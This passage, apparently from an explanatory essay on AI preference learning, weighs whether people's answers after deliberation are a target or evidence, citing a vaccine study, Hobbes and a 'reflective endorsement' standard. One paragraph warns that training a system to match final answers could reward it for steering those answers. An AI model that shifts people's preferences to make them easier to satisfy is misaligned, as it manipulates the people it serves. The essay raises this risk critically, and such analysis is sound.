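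Recording the briefing helps the learner only if people receive different briefings. Randomly assigning briefings built on different dimensions, as in the energy experiment proposed earlier, would let the learner estimate how much each briefing changes people's answers.

### Target or evidence

When a person's answers before and after deliberation conflict, a developer must decide how to use them. One option is to treat the deliberated answer as the target, so that it replaces the earlier one and the system tries to satisfy it. The other is to treat the deliberated answer as evidence, which the learner combines with earlier answers, later answers and behaviour to estimate what the person wants.

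Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* that people should choose their own future, and that powerful systems, including AI, should therefore follow people's will. They define a person's will as her final deliberate judgements about possible futures, the ones that determine her voluntary actions. By this definition, an answer she gave before deliberating is at most a step towards her will.

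The Hue vaccine study shows why this view is appealing. Giving people a night to think roughly halved what they would pay for a vaccine, so averaging their early and later answers could give a figure well above what they would pay once they remembered what else they need to buy. If the subject is unfamiliar, a person may also have had no earlier preference for the learner to preserve.

Deciding which judgement is final is difficult. Konya and colleagues take their definition of the will from Thomas Hobbes, who identified it with the last desire before an action. Participants in a Deliberative Poll usually go home without acting on their answers, and the shifts in opinion may fade, as most did after America in One Room. If a participant votes months later, her will by Hobbes's definition is the view she votes on, even if she thought about the issue more carefully at the event.

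*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a related standard called "reflective endorsement", which judges a course of events by the preferences the person has at the end of it. This allows for people who come to value something they first resisted, such as studying a difficult subject. But the verdict depends on when the assessment is made. The standard can also favour a system that changes people's preferences, since someone a chatbot has talked into wanting something will be glad to get it.

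This is the strongest reason to treat deliberated answers as evidence, at least when the system that learns from them also runs the deliberation. In the earlier example, a frame that reversed the person's preference also made her far easier to predict and satisfy. Training that rewards a system for matching people's final answers could therefore reward it for steering those answers, even if nobody intended this. The system gains less from steering if it also has to account for what people said before the conversation and what they choose weeks later.

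A preference learner can treat answers as evidence without averaging them. If g was 0.5 before deliberation and −2 afterwards, the average is −0.75, and the learner would predict a 68 per cent chance that the person chooses y. That prediction is equally poor whether the person has discovered that x is dangerous or has been temporarily influenced by a briefing. Another answer three months later would help. If g is back at 0.4, the change was probably temporary. If g is still −1.8, the change has lasted, though the frame may still have caused it.

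Testing whether deliberated answers predict later choices can't always settle whether a system should treat them as its target or as evidence, because a person may drift back to a view for bad reasons, such as a month of one-sided news. That choice should therefore depend on what the system is for. A company that asks a random sample of the public how its chatbot should handle political questions wants their considered judgement and can publish the briefing for others to criticise, so the deliberated answer is a reasonable target. An assistant that acts for one person every day should give some weight to her ordinary choices, because she usually hasn't just spent a weekend in discussion.

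When the stakes are high enough, the assistant could show her both answers and what she read between them, then let her keep one or reject both. Nielsen and Rehbeck did something similar with people's choices and rules.
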